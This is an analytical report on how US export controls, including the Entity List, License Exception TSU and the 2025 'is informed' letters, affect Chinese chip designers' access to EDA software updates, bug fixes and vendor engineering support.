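# Software updates, vendor support and new-node releases as leverage in export controls on chip design software

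## How chip designers depend on software vendors and foundries

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design, simulate and check a chip before it is manufactured. Three companies sell most of it: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, formerly Mentor Graphics, which the German group Siemens bought in 2017. Many of their customers own no factory and send their finished designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China.

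Synopsys held 31% of the worldwide market for electronic design automation (EDA) software in 2024, Cadence 30% and Siemens EDA 13%, according to TrendForce's *China Revenue at Risk as U.S. Curbs Slam EDA Giants* (2025). *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts their combined share above 85%, counting the simulation firm Ansys as part of Synopsys. Caixin Global's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025) reported that the three also control most of the Chinese market. TrendForce put China's self-sufficiency in EDA above 10% for 2024, which leaves foreign vendors less than 90%.

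The US government has used this concentration as leverage. For just under six weeks in mid-2025, it required the vendors to obtain a licence before delivering EDA software to China, but copies already installed there kept working. How much a designer loses without updates, vendor support and new releases depends on what it uses the tools for and whose files they have to read.

### From logic description to tape-out

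AMD's MI455X, an accelerator for AI data centres, illustrates the scale of chip design. According to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), its 12 logic dies contain 320 billion transistors and use 2nm and 3nm processes. These labels refer to nodes, or generations of manufacturing process, and the numbers no longer correspond to any length on the chip.

A team designing an accelerator of this class settles the architecture and then writes the logic as register transfer level (RTL) code, almost always in a language called SystemVerilog. The code specifies what every register holds and what happens to the data on each tick of the clock. For an accelerator, it covers the matrix-multiplication engines, the on-chip memory and the network that joins them. For most large chips, the design company writes only 20–30% of the RTL itself and licenses the rest as ready-made blocks, such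 as memory controllers, from Arm, Synopsys, Cadence and others.

The next step is verification, the search for errors in that logic. Simulators run the RTL as software against millions of randomly generated inputs and compare the results with a reference model. Formal tools prove mathematically that a property, such as a handshake signal never lasting more than three cycles, holds for every possible input. Emulators are large hardware systems that reproduce the chip's logic about a thousand times faster than simulators, which lets designers boot an operating system months before the first chip is made. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that verification takes 65% of design time and that a flagship AI chip needs six to twelve months of continuous emulation. Almost none of this work uses the foundry's files, because whether the logic is correct doesn't depend on which factory will make the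 chip. Few foundry changes would therefore make a simulator outdated if its updates stopped.

The foundry's process first matters at logic synthesis. A synthesis tool translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. It picks the gates from a standard cell library, a catalogue of small pre-drawn circuits that follow the rules of one manufacturing process. The library for TSMC's 2nm node holds tens of thousands of cells, because each gate comes in several sizes and speeds. An equivalence checker then proves that the netlist still does what the RTL specified. Engineers run it again after every later transformation, since the tools can introduce errors.

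A foundry gives designers the rules and models for each process in a process design kit (PDK), a set of files that the design tools read. The kit contains electrical models of the transistors, cell outlines, tables of signal delay through each gate, and layout rules. The foundry supplies it under a confidentiality agreement and keeps revising it. EDA vendors get early access so that their tools work with the kit by the time ordinary customers start designing. An accelerator team therefore depends on two suppliers it doesn't control, and their products must work with each other.

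Placement and routing turn the netlist into a physical layout. Engineers fix the positions of the large blocks and lay out the power grid. The tool then places millions of cells, builds the tree of wires that carries the clock signal, and connects everything through as many as 19 layers of metal in a high-performance AI processor. Where a signal would arrive late, the tool swaps in a stronger gate or inserts a buffer and repeats the process. This stage takes two to three months and dozens of rounds.

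The next step is sign-off, the final set of checks a design must pass before the foundry accepts it. Timing analysis adds up the delays along every path in the chip and repeats the sum for each "corner", a combination of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature. Kundojjala and colleagues count five to seven corners at 28nm and 20 to 30 or more at 3nm. Power analysis checks for places where the supply voltage sags, typically in the dense arithmetic units that fill an accelerator, and for wires that the current would wear out over the years. A layout-versus-schematic check confirms that the drawn shapes form the intended circuit. A design rule check compares the same shapes with the foundry's geometric limits, which number more than 25,000 for a 3nm process. The checking tool reads those limits from a rule deck, the machine-readable form of the foundry's rulebook.

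Designers have little choice of software for the final checks, because foundries specify which tools must perform them. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all ask for a layout that passes Siemens's Calibre, which holds more than 85% of its segment at advanced nodes.

After the last check, the team sends the layout to the foundry, a step called the tape-out. Mistakes are very expensive after this point. The same analysts estimate that a second attempt at a leading-edge node costs $50–100 million and adds a delay of six to twelve months. Mistakes are also common. According to Siemens figures that TrendForce reported in 2025, 14% of chips succeed at the first tape-out, down from 24% two years earlier, even though most of the industry had current tools and full vendor support.

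| Step | Main products | What the step needs from the foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and formal verification | VCS, Xcelium, Questa; JasperGold, VC Formal | Almost nothing |
| Emulation | Palladium, ZeBu | Almost nothing |
| Synthesis | Design Compiler, Genus | Cell library with timing and power data |
| Placement and routing | IC Compiler II, Fusion Compiler, Innovus | Cell outlines, routing rules |
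| Timing analysis | PrimeTime, Tempus | Timing data for every corner, wire models |
| Power analysis | RedHawk-SC, Voltus | Power data, current limits |
| Layout checks | Calibre, IC Validator, Pegasus | Rule deck |

Only about a third of the work, measured by time spent, depends on the foundry's files. But each step uses the output of the one before it, so one tool that is no longer compatible with the foundry's process can delay a tape-out even if every other tool works.

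### What a customer buys

Customers mostly license chip design software for a fixed term. Cadence's 2025 annual report, *Form 10-K*, describes time-based licences that generally run for two to three years and cover everything delivered at the outset plus all updates during the term. Some also let the customer use products that Cadence releases later. Cadence licenses a small portion of its software under perpetual licences, which carry no right to new technology. Synopsys sells most of its EDA tools as network licences, which let a number of engineers share the software on a defined network. The largest 50 to 100 customers in the industry sign multi-year agreements that bundle a broad range of tools into one payment.

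Along with the software, both companies provide application engineers who help customers use the tools on their own designs. Synopsys says in its annual report for fiscal 2025 that its support includes "frequent updates to maintain the utilization of the software" because technology changes rapidly. Synopsys charges for updates, so it has a commercial interest in describing them as necessary.

Chip designers have sometimes chosen to go without software updates and stayed in business. Before vendors moved to time-based contracts, roughly between 2005 and 2015, a designer typically held a perpetual licence and paid an annual maintenance fee of 15–20% for updates. Kundojjala and colleagues note that many stopped paying during downturns and stayed on old versions. But these designers chose when to stop, could get updates again by resuming payment, and were working on much simpler processes than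 today's. Customers with time-based licences no longer have this option, because they lose the software altogether if they stop paying.

### The frozen install

A frozen install is a working, licensed copy of EDA software that no longer receives updates, vendor support or new foundry-matched releases. The 2025 restrictions from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, created many of these at once. *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), an alert from the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, explained that the new rules left existing installations on Chinese premises alone but prohibited updates, patches and other services. Caixin Global reported that customers could not download software but could still use their existing licences "for now".

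A designer can lose such a tool in three ways, and they run on different clocks.

A chip designer may lose access to its software when its licence ends. A time-based contract fixes that date in advance, regardless of the software's quality. If contracts run for two to three years and their starting dates are spread evenly, the average customer has twelve to eighteen months left on the day of a cut-off, and the last customer loses access after three years. Real terms vary. Richardson and Aarne's *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls* gives one year as typical for Huawei's contracts, cites another source for three years as the usual licence, and repeats a rumour that Huawei signed a multi-year deal just before the US tightened its controls in October 2022. Buyers who expect a ban can extend their licences beforehand, and perpetual licences do not expire.

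The tool may also stop being compatible with the foundry's process. The program still runs as before, but once the foundry revises its process design kit (PDK) or opens a new node, the old version cannot handle the new files or the foundry will not accept its results. This could happen quickly at a foundry that is still changing its process, but may never happen on a mature process that the foundry has stopped revising.

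The slowest loss is in quality. The tool still works and fits the process, but a competitor with the current version gets a faster, smaller or cooler chip out of the same node, or finishes sooner. When Cadence launched its placement and routing tool Innovus in 2015, it advertised a 10–20% improvement in combined power, performance and area. A customer probably loses less by missing an ordinary release, because this was the vendor's own figure for an unusually large one. A designer can make up part of the gap with more engineers, more computing time or a bigger chip.

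### The claim and its main rival

Some analysts argue that an export ban works mainly by cutting off updates and support. They expect a Chinese designer who keeps the software to fall behind anyway, without bug fixes, help from vendor engineers, foundry-matched releases or features for new nodes. Chinese writers whom Richardson and Aarne quote make this argument about pirated copies. They say vendors and foundries update in step, so anyone who stays on an old version "will be out of sync with the foundry" and run into trouble at verification. The same reasoning applies to a lawful copy that no longer receives updates, but these writers assert the effect without measuring it.

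Richardson and Aarne think analysts have most likely credited design software with damage that hardware restrictions caused. Those analysts cite the US controls on the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019 as proof of what an EDA ban can do. But when Richardson and Aarne wrote, the US had never restricted EDA without also restricting hardware. In 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom companies need a licence to send items covered by US export rules. Huawei lost its American processors and TSMC's manufacturing as well as its design tools. Without a foundry, a company cannot ship chips, however new its software. This is the basis for the main rival claim, that access to manufacturing matters far more than access to design software.

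Huawei's later chips give the rival claim some support. In 2023 the company released the Kirin 9000S, a phone processor that SMIC makes on its 7nm process, N+2. Eric Chen, an analyst at DIGITIMES, pointed out that Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, could already design 7nm chips before the US listed it, and could have produced the new one by upgrading an older design. After a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a more recent phone processor that SMIC makes on its newer N+3 process, TechInsights concluded in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that N+3 is good enough for phones but would give low yields on the much larger chips that AI data centres need. If that is right, a Chinese team designing AI accelerators would still lack a suitable process for manufacturing its best design, even with the latest release of every software tool.

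The two claims are hard to separate because both depend on the foundry. A designer confined to SMIC needs only tools that support SMIC's processes. If SMIC had stayed at N+2, a copy of the tools that worked for the Kirin 9000S would still be sufficient, and losing updates would do its owner fairly little harm. But SMIC has since moved to N+3, and an old copy may not support each new process. For a designer that can still use TSMC, outdated software may well be the tighter limit instead of foundry access, because the designer has access to the newest nodes.

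## What US export rules do to updates and support

Frozen installs, which keep running without updates, exist because US export law controls the transfer of an item but mostly doesn't restrict later use by a customer who obtained it lawfully. An engineer in Shanghai isn't exporting anything when she opens a routing tool that her company installed in 2023, but a vendor that sends her a patch for the tool is exporting the patch and may need a licence for it, even if the vendor needed none for the original program.

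### Software, technology and the act of sending them

The Commerce Control List, published in the eCFR, covers physical goods, software and technology. Each entry has a classification number, and most EDA programs fall under 3D991. The list's headings, as published by the marine insurer Standard Club, describe 3D991 as software "specially designed" for developing, producing or using certain electronic devices, and 3E991 as technology for the same purposes. BIS controls both for anti-terrorism reasons, which alone do not require a licence for exports to an ordinary company in China. Until May 2025, vendors could therefore send most of their products and updates to most Chinese customers without a licence.

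BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* quotes a broad definition of "technology" that covers any information, tangible or not, needed to develop, produce, install, use or repair an item. The order settled charges that Cadence had supplied a Chinese military university under an alias. BIS classed the design IP (ready-made circuit blocks) in those sales as technology under 3E991. Between 2015 and 2020, the university bought about $10.8 million of IP, four times what it spent on software. A restriction that covers both 3D991 and 3E991 therefore cuts off circuit blocks along with know-how, and for some customers the blocks are a larger purchase than software.

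A software download can count as an export even if the recipient cannot run the software. After the US put Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron on the Entity List, gaps in Cadence's systems let them keep downloading its software. They could not run most of it because Cadence had withheld the licence keys, but BIS still counted the downloads as unlicensed exports.

An engineer's advice is harder to classify. Advice that helps a customer develop a chip fits the wording of 3E991, and giving it over the telephone would be a transfer, just as sending a file would. But none of the 61 violations in the Cadence order consists of advice alone. BIS cited the company's site visits, and a 2019 account plan that promised "Backend Strong Support on 7nm project", as evidence that Cadence's staff had reason to know who the customer was. The order gives vendors' lawyers little guidance on how much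 an engineer may say, so they have good reason to stop all support once a licence requirement applies. The rules are clearer about a copy of the software that reached its owner unlawfully, which no one who knows of the violation may service.

### The exception for bug fixes

Under License Exception TSU ("technology and software—unrestricted"), US rules let vendors send some patches without a licence, even where the software itself would need one. eCFR's *§ 740.13 Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)* (June 2026 text) limits these patches to correcting errors. They may go only to the customer that lawfully received the original software, and they may not "enhance the functional capacities" of the program.

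That last condition rules out much of what a chip designer wants from a new version. Support for a new node is a function that the old version lacked, and a routing algorithm that produces a smaller chip probably is too. A vendor that puts fixes and improvements into the same release would have to build a separate version with only the fixes. The exception doesn't require vendors to do this, so whether any would do it for a few restricted customers is a commercial decision.

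TSU also lets a vendor give a customer the minimum information needed to install, run, check and repair software the customer lawfully received, and train the customer's staff in those tasks. It does not cover technology for development or production. An application engineer could presumably explain why a program crashes when it loads a large file, but advice on why the customer's accelerator misses its target clock speed looks much more like help with developing a chip. Both questions can come up in the same support call, which makes this part of the exception awkward to use even where it applies.

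Vendors can use almost no licence exceptions for the customers that the US most wants to restrict. In section 744.16 of the regulations, BIS rules out exceptions for parties on the Entity List, apart from narrow carve-outs such as one for the safety of civil aviation in India and Pakistan. eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions* also bars vendors from using any exception if a party to the deal is on the Unverified List. For exports that need a licence because of a military end use or end user, BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* leaves only the exception called GOV, whose relevant part serves the US government's own staff and agencies.

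The exception does seem to apply to software that BIS controls because of its capabilities. Design software for gate-all-around transistors (GAAFETs) has its own classification, 3D006, and the July 2026 text does not list 3D006 among the items for which BIS restricts the use of exceptions. A vendor that lawfully sent such a tool to an unlisted Chinese customer, for instance before the control began, could apparently keep sending that customer updates that only fix bugs. However, BIS may suspend any exception without notice.

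### Three ways to cut a designer off

An Entity List entry targets one customer and binds every seller of items under US rules, wherever the seller is. For companies such as Huawei, it covers software, circuit blocks, patches and technical advice. It has no exception for bug fixes, so it comes closest to a complete freeze. Its weakness is that it applies only to the customer it names. A chip designer that isn't on the list can keep buying, and so can a subsidiary of a listed company if BIS hasn't listed it separately. BIS revisited the subsidiary gap in September 2025.

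In August 2022 BIS instead controlled exports of a type of software to all of China. The rule covered computer-aided design software specially designed for developing integrated circuits with any GAAFET structure, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies*. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, had agreed on the control in December 2021, so it has wider backing than a purely American measure.

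The rule's effect depends on which node a designer uses. TSMC's 3nm, 5nm and 7nm processes and SMIC's 7nm process all use the older FinFET structure, so the rule did not restrict the tools for them. It would have had little effect on a Chinese company that designs accelerators for SMIC. But it would have restricted a company that planned to move to TSMC's 2nm node, which uses GAAFETs, even if that company had good relations with its vendors.

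The "is informed" letters of May 2025 covered far more. The regulations let BIS send such letters to tell individual exporters that they need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of military use. Cadence's public account of its letter, as summarised by Kirkland & Ellis, closely matches the wording of section 744.21. BIS can act quickly because that section lets it give notice orally if a written version follows within two working days.

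These letters named China itself as the risk, whereas BIS had usually written such letters about particular customers. Kirkland & Ellis called this a novel use. A vendor that received one needed a licence for any software under 3D991 or technology under 3E991 if any party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. As written, that included the Shanghai design office of an American or European company. Only the recipients had to comply, so another American firm could still sell a competing tool, but this mattered little because three companies held most of the market.

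If the letters rested on section 744.21, as their wording suggests, the vendors could not use License Exception TSU. That would explain why the letters stopped patches as well as new versions.

| | Entity List entry | GAAFET software control (2022) | "Is informed" letters (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers affected | The listed company | All in China | All in China, and Chinese military end users abroad |
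| Who must comply | Every seller of items under US rules | Every seller of the software | The vendors that received a letter |
| New releases | Cut | Cut for GAAFET design only | Cut |
| Bug fixes | Cut | Apparently allowed for lawfully held copies | Cut |
| Engineers' help with a design | Cut | Outside the rule's description | Cut, as technology under 3E991 |
| Copies already installed | Keep running | Keep running | Keep running |

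### Forty days in 2025

Siemens and Cadence got their letters on 23 May 2025, and Synopsys reported receiving one on 29 May. A source at a Chinese chip design company told Caixin Global that on 29 May its engineers could no longer download Cadence's software or Siemens's layout checker, Calibre, but could still access Synopsys's software. According to an internal letter that Reuters saw, Synopsys told its staff in China on 30 May to halt sales and services and to take no new orders.

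Siemens gave the clearest account of what it had blocked. Tony Hemmelgarn, the head of its software business, wrote on 4 June that the company had restricted access to software and technology under both 3D991 and 3E991 (*A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*, 2025). This affected existing customers as well as new sales. For example, a customer with two years left on its contract had paid for updates and support that Siemens could no longer deliver without a licence.

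Kirkland & Ellis linked the letters to negotiations over China's rare earth exports and suggested that the US might withdraw them if relations improved. The US withdrew them on 2 July, after the two governments had reached a trade framework in London. A day later, Hemmelgarn announced in a second statement that Siemens had restored full access and resumed sales and support in China, ending a cut-off that might have lasted years.

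The vendors' results are mixed evidence of what the restriction cost them. Cadence's revenue for April to June, which included all but two days of the restriction, was about a fifth higher than a year earlier, and the company then raised its 2025 forecast. But most of its customers are outside China, so the total could easily hide a sharp fall in sales there. Synopsys did worse. It withdrew its forecasts in May, and in September its chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, told investors that the restrictions had disrupted the start of new designs in China and hurt sales of circuit blocks. He also blamed problems at a large foundry customer and some of Synopsys's own product decisions, so it is unclear how much of the damage the restriction caused.

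It makes sense that circuit blocks would suffer first, because a team usually chooses and licenses them near the start of a project. A customer that can't get them, or doubts that the vendor will be able to support them, may delay the project or choose another supplier. A team in the middle of a project already has its blocks and tools. Synopsys's account is therefore better evidence about access to 3E991 technology, and about confidence in American suppliers, than about how quickly an old version of a tool loses its value.

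Xiaomi was among the most exposed Chinese designers. On 22 May, the day before the first letters, it presented the XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes on a 3nm process. That chip's design was already finished, so the letters did not affect it. They did put its successor at risk, because Xiaomi would have needed foundry-matched releases and help from the vendors over the following year or more. The rescission removed this risk for a successor on another FinFET process, but not for one at 2nm, where the 2022 control on GAAFET software still applied.

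The 40 days are good evidence of how the cut-off works. The vendors shut off downloads within days, nobody disabled the installed copies, and the vendors restored everything quickly once BIS let them. But 40 days may be too short to show whether a designer falls behind without updates and support.

Forty days is far too short for the slow losses that the claim is about to appear. Placement and routing alone can take longer than that, so a team that started this stage on 23 May with a working version could still have been busy with it when support came back. If end dates were evenly spread, only about 4% to 5% of two- to three-year licence contracts and 11% of one-year contracts would have expired during the restriction. A designer whose tool stopped matching a revised process design kit in June could have waited until July.

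Many customers could see that the letters were part of a trade dispute and might soon be withdrawn, so waiting was reasonable. A designer who believed the cut-off was permanent would start hiring engineers, testing Chinese tools or moving a project to an older node within the first week. The episode provides very little evidence of how well these steps would work. The lack of reported project failures in mid-2025 also doesn't show how long a frozen install stays useful, since the same would be expected whether it was one year or ten.

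### The law since the letters

The vendors' relief lasted about three months. On 10 October 2025, a day after China announced new export controls on rare earths, President Trump said that the US would impose its own controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November. He did not define the term, but EDA software was an obvious candidate after the May restrictions. The controls did not take effect on that date because Trump and President Xi agreed on a truce in Busan at the end of October.

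Part of the truce concerned a rule that could have stopped updates to many more installations. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that on 29 September BIS had extended its restrictions to foreign companies owned 50% or more by parties on the Entity List and certain other lists. Stakes held by several listed owners counted together. An unlisted design firm with a listed majority owner thus lost its right to new software and, because the Entity List allows almost no exceptions, to bug fixes. The vendor might not have known that the firm was restricted, and now had to find out who owned its customers.

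This rule had been in force for six weeks when BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025. In return, China suspended the rare earth controls it had announced in October, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. Shortly before that date, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027. Unless BIS acts again, vendors will then have to stop serving the unlisted subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. An affected designer that wants the latest versions has good reason to download them before then.

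As of December 2026, a Chinese designer that isn't on a restricted list can generally buy EDA software for FinFET nodes and receive updates and support for it, as long as no other end-use restriction applies. GAAFET tools need a licence. Listed companies need a BIS licence for both new software and patches.

The newest restriction affects the foundry. It is part of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals mainly with Chinese companies' use of AI chips in foreign data centres. BIS's summary of the rule lists no control on EDA software, but the foundry restriction changes what a Chinese designer can do with a finished design.

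When a foundry makes an advanced logic chip for an outside designer, US rules presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre processor (class 3A090.a). The foundry then needs a licence to ship it to China unless it can overcome the presumption. Until November, it could do this in three main ways: if BIS had approved the designer, if the designer met the criteria for an "authorized" designer, or if an approved packaging company handled the chip (BIS, April 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a new rule narrows the options for chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. BIS wants more oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. The rule already applies, though BIS is taking comments until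 19 January 2027.

The November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers of AI accelerators to use TSMC's newest nodes, where outdated tools would hold them back most. It pushes them towards SMIC, where an update's usefulness depends partly on whether the vendors are allowed to support SMIC's processes at all.

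## Bug fixes and help from vendor engineers

EDA programs contain bugs, and designers keep finding them for years after a version comes out. A customer with vendor support can report a bug and wait for a fix, but one whose software no longer gets updates has to work around it, which is possible only if someone notices the bug. A crash is hard to miss, but some bugs let a faulty design through to the foundry without any warning.

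### How a bug gets fixed

Large chip companies employ their own teams to look after design software, so a designer whose tool crashes or gives a wrong result will often ask colleagues first. Jobverse reposted an Analog Devices advert for such a job, and the duties include submitting bug reports to vendors and following them until the vendor has dealt with them. The in-house team reproduces the fault and cuts the design down to a small test case that still triggers it. This runs faster than the full design, and the company avoids sending out its whole design along with the foundry's confidential data.

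The test case goes to an application engineer at the vendor. In a job advert, Synopsys describes this work as reproducing customers' problems, finding the root cause and pushing for a solution with the developers. The engineer may first find a workaround, a way to get the same result without the faulty part of the program. The developers then correct the code and can send the customer a test version. If it works, the correction goes into a release for all customers.

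*Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA place-and-route engines* (Cosgrove, Donaldson and Wickerson, 2026) documents most of this cycle for Vivado, AMD's design software for FPGAs, which are chips whose logic the customer configures after manufacture. The researchers ran 57,316 randomly generated netlists through placement and routing in Vivado 2024.2 and checked whether each circuit still behaved as it had before. About 3.3% failed, and they isolated two bugs from the failures. In one, Vivado replaced a signal that was always 1 with a signal that was always 0.

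AMD confirmed that bug and suggested marking the affected cells so that the tool would leave them alone. It fixed the bug in version 2025.2, two releases after the version the researchers had tested. AMD's staff also acknowledged the report of the second bug and passed it to the developers, but the researchers still had no confirmation when they published, even after asking again. Customers with full vendor support therefore sometimes wait a long time too.

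The 3.3% figure is a poor guide to real projects, because random netlists contain structures that a synthesis tool would rarely produce. An FPGA's owner can also load a corrected circuit into the same chip, which the owner of an AI accelerator cannot do. But the case shows why bug reports matter to someone whose software no longer gets updates. Vivado finished without any sign of a problem, so a user had little reason to look for one. The workaround needed no new software, so anyone with an old copy could have applied it after hearing about the bug.

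### Release schedules and version numbers

According to Synopsys (2019), the company publishes major releases, which add new functions, every 6, 9 or 12 months, depending on the product, on the second Monday of March, June, September or December. Service packs, which improve an existing version, can also appear on the last Monday of January, April, July and October. Synopsys issues urgent patches whenever it needs to. Synopsys' *Licensing, Installation & Compute Platforms* still lists the same four months for major releases.

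Customers can identify the type of release from its version number. P-2019.06 is the June 2019 version, and P-2019.06-SP1-1 is the first patch to its first service pack. The type of release matters for export controls because License Exception TSU, where vendors can use it, allows corrections but no improvements in what the software can do. The last column of the table is an interpretation of that wording and does not come from Synopsys or BIS.

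| Synopsys release type | Contents | Example | Would the US exception for bug fixes cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | New functions or changes in how the product works | P-2019.06 | No |
| Service pack | Better quality and reliability | P-2019.06-SP1 | Probably, if it adds no functions |
| Patch | Urgent bug fix | P-2019.06-SP1-1 | Probably |
| Targeted | Urgent fix or enhancement for one customer | P-2019.06-SP1-T-20190722 | Only if it is a fix |
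| Validation | Test version of a bug fix | P-2019.06-VAL-20190709 | Probably |
| Pre-production | Preview for a foundry or other partner | P-2019.06-PRE-20190519 | Probably not |

Cadence mixes fixes and improvements more freely, at least in Virtuoso, its platform for custom and analogue circuits. Marben, a user on Cadence's forum, asked which of two Virtuoso versions was newer because a layout cell would not accept a change to its parameters. Andrew Beckett, who answered for Cadence, explained that the company follows each version's base release with "incremental software releases", each containing all the fixes so far plus enhancements and new capabilities. Marben was still running the base release from November 2015, although Cadence had by then issued the 23rd incremental release.

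These releases come out about every seven or eight weeks. *Virtuoso Studio IC25.1 ISR4 Now Available* (KomalJohar, 2026) announced the fourth for the current version on 25 February. The fifth followed on 22 April (Cadence, *Virtuoso Studio IC25.1 ISR5 Now Available*, 2026) and the sixth on 9 June (Cadence, *Virtuoso Studio IC25.1 ISR6 Now Available*, 2026). The fifth adds functions such as search-and-replace, a way to reuse the results of duplicate simulations and an option to optimise the area that devices occupy, so the release as a whole probably wouldn't qualify for the exception. Synopsys, by contrast, might be able to send a restricted customer the same service pack as everyone else.

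Cadence also stops fixing old versions for customers who are still paying. Cadence's *Virtuoso ICADVM20.1 ISR18 and IC6.1.8 ISR18 Now Available* (2021) reports that the company ended one version after 13 incremental releases and told its users to move to a newer one. A later version, IC23.1, got at least 15. At seven or eight weeks per release, a version gets about two years of fixes. A supported customer then installs the next version and continues to get fixes. The owner of a frozen install loses whatever remained of the two years and can't move to the next version.

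### Crashes and silent errors

A crash typically delays a designer by hours or days. The engineer can restart from saved data, change a setting, split the block into smaller pieces or go back to an earlier version. A false alarm, in which a checking tool reports an error that isn't there, also mainly causes delay. Ferguson (2025), in *6 frequent design rule checking errors every IC designer should know*, estimates that failing the last design rule check before tape-out takes days or weeks of rework. A false alarm could cause roughly the same delay if engineers treated it as real.

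A false pass is far more dangerous, because the layout then goes to manufacturing and any error the tool missed ends up on the masks, the stencils the foundry uses to print each layer of the chip. The foundry can repeat the layout check with its own up-to-date copy of the tool, which gives a designer with old software some protection. But it can't easily repeat the timing analysis, because it receives the finished layout without most of the information on how the circuit should behave. A bug in a timing tool is therefore more likely to go unnoticed until the chip comes back from the foundry.

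Equivalence checkers are meant to catch errors like the one in Vivado, but they can fail too. In one case, engineers traced a showstopping fault in finished silicon to the way their equivalence checker handled constant signals. Finding and fixing the problem took a huge effort.

The price of a false pass depends on the node. A mask set costs more than $1 million at 28nm, more than $10 million at 7nm and up to about $40 million at 3nm, according to an older estimate in SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*. *Re-Spins Get You Fired, Says Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan* (Nenni, 2026) agrees with the top of that range, putting a set at 3nm or 2nm in the tens of millions of dollars. A second manufacturing attempt, or re-spin, doesn't always need a complete new set, but SemiAnalysis notes that it needs at least some new masks, usually for the critical layers, which makes it very expensive.

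The delay from a fault may matter more than the cost of fixing it. Wong and colleagues estimate that fabrication takes three to four months, so even a fault that engineers can correct in a day delays the chip by at least that long. The estimate of $50–100 million and six to twelve months for a second attempt at a leading-edge node covers the engineers' work as well as fabrication. For comparison, Schirrmeister, Horner and Koelling (2025), in *10 Tips for First-Pass Silicon Success in AI Chip Development*, put the total cost of a custom AI chip on an advanced node at easily more than $100 million.

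Re-spinning a chip to fix an error may require a Chinese designer to replace more masks at SMIC than a competitor would at TSMC, because SMIC makes its 7nm chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which TSMC uses for its finest layers. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, Aki Fujimura, the head of the mask software company D2S, said that some chips needed more than 100 masks before EUV arrived. A single EUV exposure can replace two or three of the older kind, and companies without EUV have to consider three or four exposures for some layers at 7nm. Each non-EUV mask is cheaper, however, so the total cost is not necessarily higher.

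Designers with current software and full support also need re-spins. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents on chip projects reported that their first silicon worked, down from 14.4% in 2024. The sample is small, as Siemens surveyed only 320 people working on such projects, and 5% is about 16 of them. Harry Foster, who presented the results, named logic errors as a major cause of re-spins, along with problems in firmware, security, power, clocking and timing. He did not mention bugs in design tools, but he works for a company that sells such tools and may be less likely to bring them up.

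This high failure rate makes a bug in an old tool less harmful than the price of a re-spin suggests. If 19 out of 20 projects need a second attempt anyway, the bug will rarely turn a success into a failure. Engineers may find its effects in the first silicon and correct them along with the other errors, at little extra cost. The damage is greater if other faults mask the bug and it forces a third attempt. If losing bug fixes raised the chance of one additional attempt by ten percentage points, it would add an expected $5–10 million and about three to five weeks to a project at a leading-edge node. Ten points is only an illustration, but the increase would have to be much larger to stop a well-funded company from designing accelerators.

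The probability could rise over time. When a false pass ruins one customer's chip, the vendor can find the cause and fix the tool for everyone who gets updates. The owner of a frozen install keeps the bug and may never hear about it. Crashes don't create this problem because each user notices them without being told. Chinese designers with frozen copies could warn one another, but they would have to share reports that companies usually keep secret, and they would have far fewer users to draw on than the vendor does worldwide.

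### What application engineers know

Application engineers pass on bug reports and also help customers with their designs. One with 15 years of experience claimed on Cadence's blog that application engineers take part in every customer's tape-out and that customers call on them "when the challenges get really tough". The same engineer rejected the common belief that the job consists of unlocking hidden switches. Application engineers work on many kinds of designs and on different nodes, so each customer benefits from what they learned elsewhere.

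A manual can't easily replace this experience. It describes what each setting in a placement and routing tool does, but a designer needs to know which combination works for, say, a large array of arithmetic units on a particular 5nm process. Someone who has helped several other teams with similar chips can suggest a good starting point, and can also help when a design gets stuck. If every repair to one slow path makes another too slow, the cause may be the position the team chose for a memory block months earlier. An engineer who has seen this problem before might recognise it in an afternoon.

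Some problems involve products from several suppliers. Cadence's *Simple Steps to Debug DRC Violations Undetected in EDI System* (2012) deals with a layout that passes the checks built into the placement and routing tool but fails at sign-off. The cause may be a bug in one of the tools, a wrong rule in the cell library or a fault in the foundry's rule deck. The designer can correct a few errors by hand, but if there are many, the designer has to find out which supplier's product is at fault. A vendor's engineer has probably seen more of these conflicts than anyone at the customer.

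In the job advert *Staff Application Engineer*, Synopsys promises that the successful candidate will speed up customers' tape-outs "by weeks". Placement and routing take two to three months, so saving a few weeks would be substantial, but a recruitment advert is weak evidence. Some of the engineers' knowledge also reaches customers in writing. The duties in another Synopsys advert, *Staff Applications Engineer*, include maintaining a collection of best practices and troubleshooting advice for customers and support staff. A customer that saved this material before a cut-off would still have it afterwards.

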